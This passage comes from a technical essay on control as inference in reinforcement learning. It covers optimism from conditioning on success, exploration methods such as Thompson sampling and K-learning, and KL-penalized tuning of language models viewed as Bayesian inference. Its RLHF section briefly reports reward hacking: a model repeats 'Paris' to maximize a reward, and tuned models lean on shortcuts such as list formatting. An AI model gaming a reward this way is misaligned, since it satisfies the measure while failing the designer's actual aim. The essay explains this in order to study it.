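| −0.5 | −4.49 | 0.18 |
| Approaching 0 | −9.00 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | −9.89 | 0.0010 |

Levine's corrected policy is the risk-neutral case, where η is near zero. Ito and Kashima prove that the policy approaches the exact posterior's as η approaches −1, so the exact posterior is at the risk-seeking end of the range. A positive η produces a cautious agent, which exact conditioning cannot produce at any temperature. When the dynamics are deterministic, η does not affect the policy.

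They argue that caution makes a controller more robust and that seeking risk can help a learner explore. They also derive a version of soft actor-critic with only small changes. But somebody has to choose η, and success in the model doesn't help with that choice.

### Inference over whole policies

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, treats the policy as the unknown quantity, which avoids both optimality variables and fixed-dynamics corrections. He considers deterministic policies, which assign one action to each state, and weights each by the exponential of its expected total reward. Our gamble has two such policies, "safe" with weight exp(−3) and "risky" with weight exp(−9). Normalizing these weights gives the risky policy a probability of 0.0025, the same as under Levine's correction.

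The order of operations explains the result. Tolpin averages the reward over chance before taking the exponential, so a policy gets no extra credit for its lucky runs. Conditioning on O instead takes the exponential of each run's reward before averaging.

Tolpin's method differs from Levine's when an agent can return to a state. In one of his examples, one action gives no reward and has a 50% chance of returning the agent to the start, otherwise ending the task. The other action ends the task immediately with a reward of 1. Tolpin's method gives the rewarding action a probability of 0.73. Maximizing reward plus entropy gives it only 0.55, because returning to the start allows another random choice, which adds entropy. Under Tolpin's method, the agent draws a policy once and keeps to it, so it gains nothing from returning.

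The approximations that larger problems require can reintroduce optimism. Tolpin's algorithm simulates ten runs at a time and gives more weight to those with higher rewards, so a bad policy can gain weight from a lucky run. To prevent this, he gives runs that take the same action in the same state the same random outcome. He tested this on a slippery grid where the agent starts near a swamp and should move down to avoid slipping into it. The policy mostly moved down when runs shared random outcomes, but frequently moved right when each run had its own.

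Tolpin interprets the spread of the posterior, which is calculated without any observations, as uncertainty about the agent's preferences. On this reading, a reward difference of 6 between the two policies means the agent strongly prefers the safe one.

### Evidence that must not change beliefs about the world

Conditioning on evidence changes the probability of anything the evidence bears on. When the commuter finds her train still at the platform, she becomes more confident that the traffic was light, and it would be a mistake for her to revise all her other opinions but not that one. O = 1 bears on the outcome of the gamble as well as on the action, but under Levine's correction it changes only the probabilities of the actions. If the agent had learned that O = 1, leaving the probabilities of the outcomes unchanged would also be a mistake.

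Statisticians often restrict the distributions they consider, usually because the exact posterior is too hard to compute, and they welcome a closer approximation. A defender of the evidence reading could cite this practice, but in the gamble the exact posterior takes three lines of arithmetic, and an agent that adopts its action probabilities earns −7.0 instead of −3.01. The restriction here is meant to keep out part of what the supposed evidence implies. Rawat calls the optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature".

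The posterior is nevertheless the right answer to a different question: what probably happened, if I succeeded? The friend who guessed the commuter's road was answering the same kind of question. Suppose that success is a real event that occurs with the probabilities in the model. If 10,000 agents play safe and 10,000 gamble, about 498 of the safe agents succeed. Of the gamblers, 1,000 get the good outcome and all succeed, while the other 9,000 produce less than one success on average. A successful agent therefore has a 67% chance of having gambled, and a successful gambler almost certainly got the good outcome.

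The commuter's friend was misled by her habits, but here the priors are equal. The risky action is twice as likely to make O = 1, at 10% against 5%. Adopting the posterior raises the probability of success from 0.075 to 0.083, as *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* would predict, but lowers average reward from −6 to −7.0. Gambling would be sensible if O = 1 were valuable in itself, but the designer wanted reward and introduced O only to express it.

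In the gamble, conditioning on success overestimates the probability of good luck. In the example of the two hospitals, it instead underestimated how well the doctors would later choose treatments, because it assumed they would pick at random. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, call this second error incoherence and show that repeating the conditioning with the improved policy as the new prior reduces it. With deterministic dynamics, repeating the conditioning in this way is equivalent to lowering the temperature. The equivalence fails when chance affects the outcome, and in the gamble a lower temperature only makes the agent more reckless.

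Luck can also mislead a program that learns from recorded attempts. If we ask it for a total reward of 0 in the gamble, every matching record shows an agent that gambled and won. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) proposes grouping attempts and labeling each with its group's average reward. All the gambles would then have the label −9, and a request for −3 would lead to the safe action. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) argues that the groups can still carry information about chance events that the agent cannot reproduce, and aims to condition only on the parts of the future that the agent can control. A later version of *You Can't Count on Luck* acknowledges an error in its original proof, and its guarantees now require a policy that remembers the whole attempt.

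### Observing an action and choosing one

A similar mistake can occur without an optimality variable, when a program treats its own action as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A program that learns from the expert's record, without seeing what the expert knew, correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens will hold the prize.

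The program has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then conditions on its choice as though the expert had made it, it assigns probability one to the prize being in that box. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. Treating the choice as an intervention prevents this by cutting the link between the prize's location and the choice. The program then assigns the correct probability of one half to finding the prize.

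They also simulated a task with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and an expert who knows the best one plays it on 60% of turns. In three runs of twenty turns, an imitator that conditioned on its own past actions settled on the best machine once. In the other two runs it mostly repeated an early choice of a worse machine. An imitator that treated its past actions as interventions was mainly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs are few, but the reason for the difference is clear. An imitator that picks a machine at random learns nothing from the pick itself about which machine is best, yet conditioning treats the pick as evidence. The two methods agree when the imitator can see everything that influenced the expert's choice.

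*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) extends the argument to language models, which predict each token from the preceding text, including their own earlier output. If a model guesses that Maxwell wrote a passage, it may then treat that guess as evidence about who the author was.

Ortega and colleagues apply the same reasoning to goals. A planner that conditions on a desired result has chosen that result, so the choice carries no information about hidden facts. Suppose a die already lies under a cup and will determine the outcome of the risky action. Conditioning on success raises the probability that the die shows a favorable number, although nobody has looked under the cup.

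Treating only the action as an intervention does not solve the problem in our gamble. No hidden fact influences the agent's choice, so the good outcome has a probability of 0.1 whether we observe the risky action or set it. In both cases, the probability rises to 0.9996 only when we also condition on O = 1. Intervening on O doesn't help either, because it leaves both actions at their prior probability of one half. The agent has to leave O out when it predicts each action's outcome. Ortega and colleagues note that control engineers already work this way, treating an action as a label that selects one distribution over outcomes and assigning it no probability. If the agent sets each action in turn and does not condition on success, it compares −3 with −9.

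## An untried action and two meanings of "probably optimal"

The agent in the gamble knew the odds before it chose. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually has to discover how the world works by acting in it, so it must sometimes give up reward now to learn something it can use later. O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that control as inference handles this badly because it uses "the probability that the action is optimal" for two quantities, which can differ greatly. One is the agent's degree of belief that an action is the best available, given everything it has seen. The other is the exponential of the reward the agent expects, rescaled so that the scores of all the actions sum to one.

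### Ten actions, one of them untried

In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses among N actions. The agent knows that action 1 gives a reward of 1. It has never tried action 2, which gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. Each of the other actions gives slightly less than 1. Suppose N is 10 and actions 3 to 10 each give 0.999.

Action 2 is best if its reward is 2, and otherwise action 1 is best. Each therefore has a 0.5 probability of being best, and the other eight actions have a probability of zero.

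The exponential rule starts by replacing each uncertain payoff with its average, which for action 2 is 0. If β is one divided by the temperature, the score of action 2 is

exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(β) + 8 × exp(0.999β))

This gives the following results:

| | Probability of being best | Exponential score, β = 1 | Exponential score, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Action 2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.0008 |
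| The other eight together | 0 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

An agent that acts on these scores spends most of its time on actions that it could know are not the best.

The two quantities also differ when the agent knows everything. In the earlier task with L and R, L was certainly the better action, but its posterior was only 0.81 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature closed that gap, but it widens the gap here because the score depends only on action 2's average payoff, not on the chance that it pays 2.

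Raising β from 1 to 5 is equivalent to multiplying every payoff by five. That doesn't change whether action 2 is the best action, so a degree of belief that it is best should stay at 0.5.

### The cost of finding out

Researchers often measure exploration by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with always taking the best action. If action 2 gives a reward of −2, trying it once adds 3 to the regret, because the agent could have had 1. Trying it therefore adds 1.5 on average. If action 2 gives 2, never trying it adds 1 per round, which averages to 0.5 per round over both possibilities. With more than three rounds to go, the agent should try action 2 immediately and then keep to whichever of the first two actions is better.

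This is the Bayes-optimal strategy, the one with the lowest average regret under the agent's initial beliefs, and its regret is 1.5. To find it, the agent must consider what it might learn and how it would then act. The number of possible sequences of actions, observations and revised beliefs grows exponentially with the length of the problem, so practical algorithms need shortcuts.

O'Donoghue and colleagues test soft Q-learning, a version of control as inference that applies the exponential rule to estimated average rewards. In their simulations, its regret grew with the number of actions even at the best setting of β, which is close to zero and makes the agent choose almost at random. With ten actions, an agent choosing at random takes ten rounds on average to try action 2, while an agent with β = 5 takes about 1,330.

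If β stays fixed, the agent keeps losing reward even after it learns that action 2 gives a reward of 2. With β = 5, it still takes a different action in about 6% of rounds. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* proves more generally that, at any fixed temperature, the agent keeps taking every action with at least some minimum probability, so its regret can grow in proportion to the number of attempts.

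### Thompson sampling

Thompson proposed an alternative in 1933. Before each attempt, the agent draws one possible world at random from its current beliefs, works out the best policy for that world and follows it for the whole attempt. The agent therefore chooses each policy with the probability that the policy is best under its current beliefs.

In the example, the agent has an even chance of drawing a world in which the reward for action 2 is 2. If it draws that world, it tries action 2 and learns the true reward. Otherwise it takes action 1, learns nothing new and draws again. If the true reward is −2, the agent eventually loses 3 by trying action 2. If the true reward is 2, the agent loses 1 for each round it delays, and it delays for one round on average. The average regret is (3 + 1) / 2, or 2.

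The probabilities in Thompson sampling are conditional on what the agent has seen, which is evidence in the ordinary sense. But a correct degree of belief is not always a good guide to how often to take an action. Suppose the bad payoff were −200 instead of −2. The probability that action 2 is best would still be 0.5, so Thompson sampling would try it just as soon and lose 100.5 on average by doing so. With 100 rounds to go, an agent that never tried it would lose only 50 on average.

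### K-learning and the order of averaging

O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, introduced another method, called K-learning. The later critique presents it as a small repair to control as inference. Instead of taking the exponential of an action's average payoff, K-learning averages the exponentials of the payoffs it might have. The weight of action 2 becomes

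½ exp(2β) + ½ exp(−2β)

At β = 5, the average of the exponential is about 11,000, whereas the exponential of the average is 1. Using the average of the exponential instead raises the probability of choosing action 2 from 0.0008 to 0.89.

K-learning also chooses β, by minimizing an upper bound on the payoff of the best action. With ten actions, β is about 4.9 and the agent takes action 2 with probability 0.88. Once the agent has tried action 2, nothing remains uncertain, so β becomes infinite and the agent always takes the best action. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that K-learning had an average regret of at most 2.2, close to that of Thompson sampling.

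Taking the exponential before the average made the agent reckless in the gamble, but it helps here because it applies to a different kind of uncertainty. O'Donoghue explains the difference with a biased coin. After many tosses, we know its probability of heads quite precisely, but the next toss is as random as ever. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data would reduce, such as our initial uncertainty about the coin's bias.

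If a fair coin toss decided each time whether action 2's payoff was 2 or −2, its average payoff would be known to be 0. K-learning would then give it a weight of exp(0), as the exponential rule does, because K-learning is optimistic only about average payoffs that the agent doesn't know. Optimism about the coin toss would lose the agent an average of 1, compared with the best action, every time it took action 2. When the payoff is fixed but unknown, an agent that wrongly hopes for 2 loses 3 only once, because it then knows that the payoff is −2.

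In longer problems, K-learning adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each action and then computes soft values. The bonus is σ²β/(2n), where n is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state and σ is a constant that reflects how uncertain the rewards and dynamics are. At a given β, an action taken ten times gets a tenth of the bonus of an action taken once.

K-learning's scores are not degrees of belief either. At β = 5, it gives action 2 a probability of 0.89, although that action's probability of being best is 0.5, and gives nearly 0.10 to the eight actions that cannot be best. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove an upper bound on the KL divergence between the true probabilities of being best and the K-learning policy. They average over the true probabilities, the opposite direction from Levine's correction, because the divergence is then infinite if the policy rules out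 an action that might be best. The bound therefore ensures that K-learning gives every such action a nonzero probability.

### Tests on grids and neural networks

To test exploration over many steps, O'Donoghue and colleagues used DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent starts at the top left. At each step it drops one row and moves either left, with no penalty, or right, with a small one. The only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, and to reach it the agent must move right at every step. Until it gets there, it has seen only that moving right brings a penalty. On a grid with 20 rows, an agent that chooses directions at random reaches the corner about once in a million attempts.

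Thompson sampling and K-learning still performed well as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning's learning time rose steeply. The same pattern appeared when small neural networks replaced the tables of values and disagreement among several networks served as a proxy for the agent's uncertainty. On *bsuite*, a wider set of benchmark tasks, soft Q-learning did much worse than the other two methods on tasks that require exploration.

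Soft Q-learning also did worse on some basic tasks. O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute this to a temperature they had tuned for DeepSea, which caused too many random actions elsewhere, so those scores are weak evidence about the framework. Osband, who co-wrote the critique, had earlier helped to introduce DeepSea as a task that needs persistent exploration. The results show clearly how soft Q-learning fails, but not how often practical tasks need such exploration.

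### What the framework was built for

Much of the mathematics behind control as inference comes from optimal control, where the dynamics and costs are known, so the agent has nothing to explore. When Toussaint's simulated robot reached around a table, for example, the difficulty was computing a good movement, not discovering how the robot's joints worked.

This defense is only partial. Levine describes the dynamics as "in general unknown" and lists "a natural exploration strategy" among the framework's benefits, but that strategy is only the undirected randomness that comes from maximizing entropy.

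O'Donoghue and colleagues agree that algorithms from this family can perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck, and that they are often easy to implement with neural networks. They also accept reading the "probabilities" as dummy variables that help to derive an algorithm and don't represent anyone's belief about which action is best. Levine similarly remarks that including O is a notational convenience. The critique applies to anyone who instead treats the result as what an uncertain agent ought to believe.

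### Optimality as an event

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) keeps the idea of inferring which actions are optimal but defines optimality as something that either holds or doesn't. A state-action pair is optimal if an agent that always takes the best action reaches that state and takes that action there. Whether a pair is optimal depends on the real rewards and dynamics, which the agent can learn about.

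Their example is a chain of states. At each state, the agent can leave for a reward of 0 or move right for a tiny negative reward. The reward at the last state is fixed, and is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If it is 1, the agent should go all the way to the end, and if it is −1, the agent should leave immediately. Moving right a few times and then leaving is not optimal in either case.

At every state along the chain, "move right" has a 0.5 probability of being the best action. An agent that draws a new action from these correct probabilities at each state reaches the end of a ten-move chain once in 1,024 attempts on average, no more often than with soft Q-learning. Thompson sampling draws one world and keeps to it for the whole attempt, so it reaches the end after two attempts on average.

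Tarbouriech and colleagues' definition of optimality produces the same consistency. The agent moves right from the first state with probability 0.5. At the next state, it acts on the probability that each action is best, given that all its earlier moves were best. Moving right can have been best only if the end of the chain gives a reward of 1, so the agent keeps moving right.

This policy conditions on unobserved optimality as a supposition, which keeps the agent to one plan. The agent learns nothing about the last state by moving right, so its belief that this state gives a reward of 1 should remain at 0.5 until it gets there. If it treated its own first move as evidence, it would repeat the mistake of the program that picked a box at random and then assigned probability 1 to the prize being in that box.

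The probability that each state and action is optimal in this sense equals how often Thompson sampling visits them on average. Computing these probabilities directly is usually too hard, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with an algorithm called VAPOR, which maximizes

Σ λ(s, a) × [expected reward(s, a) + σ(s, a) × √(−2 log λ(s, a))]

Here λ(s, a) is the probability of visiting state s and taking action a there, and σ(s, a) measures how uncertain the agent is about the reward. The second term in the brackets encourages the agent to try state-action pairs whose reward is uncertain, and it disappears where σ is zero. In Levine's objective, by contrast, the entropy bonus stays the same however much the agent learns.

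VAPOR learned faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning on large DeepSea grids. Tarbouriech and colleagues also tested a simplified version with neural networks on 57 Atari games. This version matched a comparison agent's best median score in about half as many frames of play. When the comparison agent was given a fixed entropy bonus, the simplified version matched its best score in about two thirds as many frames.

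Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, instead keep O and add a second yes-or-no variable, U, for uncertainty. The agent then maximizes

(1 − P(U = 1)) × estimated reward + P(U = 1) × epistemic uncertainty

Suppose an action has an estimated reward of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(U = 1) equals the uncertainty. The action then counts as worth 0.35. If further attempts reduce the uncertainty to 0.1 and the estimate doesn't change, it counts as worth 0.19. Ma and Lee prove that, over a long enough period, the method's regret is close to the lowest that any algorithm can guarantee. Nobody observes U or O, but the probability of U depends on what the agent has seen.

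### A sigmoid and an exponential compared

If no one can check whether O occurred, its probability could depend on reward in many ways. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) allows any function that rises with value and stays between 0 and 1, and uses the exponential as one example.

Piray compares the exponential with the sigmoid by how much reward an agent loses when it uses each one. Each simulated agent chose 200 times among four options and knew how much each one's average payoff drifted and how noisy its observed payoffs were. Over 1,000 runs, the average regret, with later losses discounted, was:

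| What differed between options | No exploration | Exponential | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift and noise | 59 | 164 | 39 |
| Noise | 85 | 197 | 74 |
| Drift | 323 | 551 | 103 |

The exponential did worse than no exploration. In the ten-action problem, it explored too little because the agent replaced an uncertain payoff with its average. Piray's version accounts for the uncertainty and explores far too much. Its bonus for an option is the variance of the agent's belief about the option's next average payoff, divided by 1 − γ, or 20 times the variance when γ is 0.95. The variance starts at 26 or more, so the bonus starts above 500, although the average payoffs start within about 10 of zero. Piray's sigmoid formula gives a starting bonus of about 3 for an option with low drift and noise.

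With the exponential, the agent's posterior also doesn't depend on how informative an observation would be. If an option's average payoff is x and the noise has variance v, the average of exp(payoff) is exp(x + v/2). The factor exp(v/2) is the same for every x, so it cancels when the agent computes its posterior. With a sigmoid, noise makes the probability of O depend less on x, so it shrinks the bonus in Piray's formula.

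K-learning's bonus is also proportional to a variance, but K-learning adjusts the multiplier instead of fixing it at 20. Piray's results therefore count against this exponential rule, not against every method that averages exponentials over uncertain payoffs. They also don't make the sigmoid a true description of O. Piray's agent still conditions on success at every future step, which it never observes.

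### Finding out whether an action is best

In the ten-action problem, whether action 2 is the best action is a fact that the agent doesn't yet know. The agent can find out by trying the action once, and may learn that it isn't the best. Tarbouriech and colleagues accordingly treat rewards as observed and optimality as unobserved in their graphical model, whereas they describe the optimality variables in Levine's model as observed.

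Whether action 2 is best still depends partly on what the designer wants. If the designer decided that action 1 was worth 3 instead of 1, the probability that action 2 is best would fall to zero without any new observation. But once the designer has settled what each outcome is worth, only evidence should change that probability.

The evidence may also be partial. Suppose action 2's payoffs follow a bell curve with an average of either 2 or −2 and a standard deviation of 4. A payoff of 4 should raise the agent's probability that action 2 is best from 0.5 to 0.73, and a payoff of −4 should lower it to 0.27. If the agent never tries action 2, the probability should stay at 0.5, even if the agent conditions on O = 1 at every step of its planning.

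## Language models tuned by reward as Bayesian updating

In most of the examples so far, the action prior was a placeholder, such as equal probability for every action, but a language model learns its prior from text. Its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text, so it gives every possible answer to a question some probability before any tuning by reward. They then often tune it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and may also penalize the model for moving away from its original probabilities. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that tuning with this penalty is a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior.

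### The penalty and the best policy

For a given question, let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability that the tuned model does. Tuning aims to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence of the tuned model from the original, and the positive number β sets the price of moving away. To find the best tuned model, define

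π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this formula gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. When we put that into the objective, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

β log Z − β × KL divergence of π from π*

As in the proof for reward plus entropy, this is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose the original model gives a routine answer, with reward 0, with probability 0.9 and a better answer, with reward 2, with probability 0.1. At β = 1, the better answer has a weight of 0.1 × exp(2), or about 0.74, and the routine one has a weight of 0.9, so the better answer's new probability is 0.45. At β = 0.5, it is 0.86. The two answers are equally likely when β is about 0.91.

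At β = 1, the best tuned model scores 0.49 on the objective and the original model scores 0.20. A model that always gives the better answer scores −0.30, because raising that answer's probability from 0.1 to 1 incurs a penalty of log 10, or 2.30, which is more than the reward.

### The original model as a prior

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues derive the formula from Levine's optimality variable, with P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)) and β = 1. They require the reward to be negative "for technical reasons", which here means subtracting at least 2 from both rewards.

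They prefer this reading because it explains why developers need the penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, even if many other answers are good. A blog version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives the example of a model that received a reward of 1 for any text containing "Paris". One mention was enough for the full reward, but the model learned to repeat the word as often as possible. Conditioning the original model on "contains Paris" would have kept all its sentences that mention Paris, in their original proportions.

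Korbak and colleagues also argue that the Bayesian view separates two kinds of failure. A developer may define the wrong posterior, or define the right one and approximate it badly.

The prior in this update is real, but it describes what the model writes. Like the commuter's habit of taking the main road, the 0.9 is how often the model gives the routine answer, not how likely that answer is to be the better one. The posterior of 0.45 is also a probability about which answer the model gave, if O = 1. Korbak and colleagues describe the update as conforming to "evidence provided by the assumption" that the model is optimal, but nobody has checked that assumption, so it is a supposition rather than evidence.

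### Appending tokens

The optimism problem from the gamble doesn't arise within a single answer. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. Only the model's choice of tokens is random, so conditioning on a high reward can only change which tokens it chooses. A sufficiently flexible model could therefore reproduce the exact posterior without a correction for the dynamics.

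The dynamics become random again when the model converses with a person or uses a search engine. Conditioning a whole conversation on success would make helpful replies and useful search results look more probable than they are. Developers can avoid this by taking the replies and results from real users and tools, and applying the KL penalty only to the model's own tokens. This keeps the dynamics at their true probabilities, as Levine's correction does.

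A commenter on the blog post raises this case and argues that an interacting model should be a good policy, not a faithful copy of a distribution. In reply, Korbak's side concedes much of this. They describe the policy as a separate distribution for each situation, and accept that a developer of such a system arguably wants each distribution to collapse onto the best action.

### The human choices behind a reward

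Many rewards come from recorded human choices. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength of exp(r). The probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j is

exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

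In this model, exp(r) is the odds that an answer with reward r beats one with reward 0. When r is 2, the odds are 7.4 to 1, so the answer wins 88% of the time.

This suggests an event that O = 1 could stand for, namely that a judge preferred this answer to a fixed rival. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, condition on such an event. The likelihood is then a sigmoid instead of an exponential. If the rival has a reward of 0, the routine answer in our example wins half the time, and

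P(better answer | it won) = 0.1 × 0.88 / (0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.16

The exponential rule gave 0.45. The two rules agree if the rival is much better than both answers:

| Rival's reward | Routine answer wins | Better answer wins | Posterior for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.047 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00034 | 0.45 |

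Against a very strong rival, the answer's own strength adds almost nothing to the denominator of the Bradley–Terry formula, so the answer's chance of winning is close to exp(r) divided by the rival's strength. The rival's strength is the same for every answer, so it cancels. Tuning at β = 1 therefore amounts to supposing that the answer beat a rival it would almost never beat. Tuning amounts to supposing two such independent wins at β = 0.5 and ten at β = 0.1.

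Comparing an answer with a named rival avoids the arbitrary size of Levine's probabilities. If we add 5 to every reward, the rival's reward also rises by 5 and the chance of winning stays the same. We could also check the figure of 88% by showing both answers to many people. The recorded choices are evidence about what people prefer, since each judge could have picked the other answer. But the tuned model usually writes an answer that no judge has compared with anything, so its win is only assumed.

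The event also depends on who judges. Korbak and colleagues report that annotators agreed with each other on 68% of comparisons in one project and 72% in another.

Wang and colleagues' choice of event affects how strongly tuning favors one good answer over another. Suppose two answers beat the rival 99% and 99.9% of the time, a difference people would hardly notice. Tuning under the exponential rule at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by ten, while conditioning on a win multiplies them by 1.01.

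The rule also changes how rewards for different qualities combine. Suppose one answer wins 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another wins 45% and 99%. Their total rewards are equal, but if the two judgments are independent, the first answer wins on both 81% of the time and the second only 45%.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, using human comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The answer to beat was a variation of "I can't answer that" for harmlessness, and one at the estimated 85th percentile of the model's own answers for helpfulness. Tuning on the logarithm of the chance of winning worked better than tuning on the raw reward at every distance from the original model. It also produced models that relied less on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.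 Two other language models judged these results, which are therefore only indirect evidence of what people would prefer.

The developer still chooses the rival. In our example, raising the rival's reward from 0 to 2 doubles the better answer's posterior probability, even though no one has made a new judgment.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is correct. Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and the original model is correct 10% of the time. Answers sampled from the posterior are correct 23% of the time at β = 1 and 99.96% of the time at β = 0.1.

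We can think of O = 1 here as a pass from an imperfect examiner, who passes every correct answer and passes a wrong one with probability exp(−1/β). This probability is 37% at β = 1 and about one in 22,000 at β = 0.1. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves that as β approaches zero, the posterior becomes the original model with its wrong answers removed and the relative proportions of its correct answers unchanged. In this limit, O = 1 means exactly that the checker accepts the answer.

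With rejection sampling, the developer knows that every answer kept has passed the check. But nobody knows whether a model trained on those answers has answered a new question correctly until the checker runs again.

### Sampling from the posterior

Tuning changes the model's parameters to approximate the posterior. A developer can instead leave the parameters unchanged and sample from the posterior when someone asks a question. The simplest way to do this is to generate answers and discard the wrong ones, but it can be very slow if correct answers are rare.

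With graded rewards, a program can draw N answers and pick one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). In our example at β = 1, this "soft best-of-N" method returns the better answer with probability 0.17 for N = 2, 0.35 for N = 10 and 0.44 for N = 100, approaching the exact 0.45. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) bounds the remaining KL divergence by log(1 + v/N), where v is the variance of exp(r/β) under the original model divided by the square of its mean. In our example v is 1.37, but it is much larger when a few rare answers have most of the weight, and the program then needs many more draws.

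*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that writes many texts in parallel. After each token, the program can copy the promising texts and drop others, so it doesn't have to finish every unpromising one. It scores each partial text with a "twist function", a learned estimate of the average final weight of all the texts that could follow. An exact twist function would equal Levine's backward message.

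The paper also measures how close different methods come to the posterior. In one test, the language model GPT-2 Medium continued the words "I bought this", and the posterior conditioned on a classifier labeling the text a one-star review. In another, a small story-writing model had to fill in 15 tokens so that they led into ten given ones. The table compares generation guided by twist functions with two ways of tuning the model. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and DPG fits the model to samples from the posterior. Each cell gives the KL divergence averaged first over the method's own texts and then over the posterior's:

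| Method | One-star reviews | Filling in text |
|---|---|---|
| Twist functions | 0.55, 0.47 | 23.9, 8.9 |
| DPG | 0.72, 0.57 | 13.3, 4.9 |
| PPO | 1.04, 0.87 | 19.4, 14.1 |

The twist functions here are the version Zhao and colleagues introduced. This version came closest to the posterior on the reviews, while DPG did best at filling in text, where exact posterior samples were easy to obtain. The researchers had the model write 25 tokens and then hid the first 15, so the hidden tokens were an exact posterior sample.

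The ten visible tokens are evidence in the ordinary sense, because anyone can read them and the model could have written others. In the review test, by contrast, nobody had seen a one-star review of the item that "I" bought. The same algorithm handles both cases because it needs only the likelihood, not the reason for conditioning.

Researchers have since applied similar methods to reasoning. *Rollout Roulette* (2025) copies and drops partial solutions according to a reward model's scores. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) also treats reasoning as sampling from a posterior, with the original model as the prior. It notes that the ideal twist function is intractable to compute, so a program must use an approximate reward model instead.

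*The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) considers a program that learns an initially unknown reward from noisy feedback. The program aims to sample from π*, not to find the single best action. One of the paper's algorithms, TS², adapts Thompson sampling by drawing a reward function from the current posterior over reward functions and sampling as if that function were correct. It therefore uses two posteriors, the one over reward functions, which is based on the feedback received, and one over actions, which is formed by weighting actions with exp(r/β).

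### Why tuned models give less varied answers

Tuned models are often more accurate but less varied than the originals. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute this to how training approximates the posterior. Standard methods minimize a KL divergence averaged over the tuned model's own answers, which heavily penalizes giving answers that the posterior rules out but only mildly penalizes leaving out good ones. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that averaging over the posterior instead would require samples from it, which are hard to get.

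Kruszewski and colleagues tested a family of measures between these two extremes. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They used 10,000 problems, kept 200 for testing, and sampled 256 attempts at each test problem. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, made the first attempt much more likely to succeed. But with 16 attempts each, the original model solved more problems than the one tuned with GRPO, which wrote the same proof 16 times for one problem. A model tuned with a measure closer to averaging over the posterior improved less on the first attempt but solved the most problems within 256 attempts.

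*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the posterior itself often has little variety. A sufficiently flexible model reaches the same posterior whichever way training averages the divergence. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, if two answers were equally likely under the original model, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If two correct answers have equal rewards and the original model preferred one nine to one, the posterior keeps that ratio at every β.

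Both explanations can be right, but they account for different losses. In the Lean test, removing the original model's wrong proofs would leave a model that solves every problem the original could ever solve, on the first attempt. The posterior therefore can't be the cause when tuning makes a solvable problem unsolvable, though it can be when a model keeps giving the same one of several good answers.

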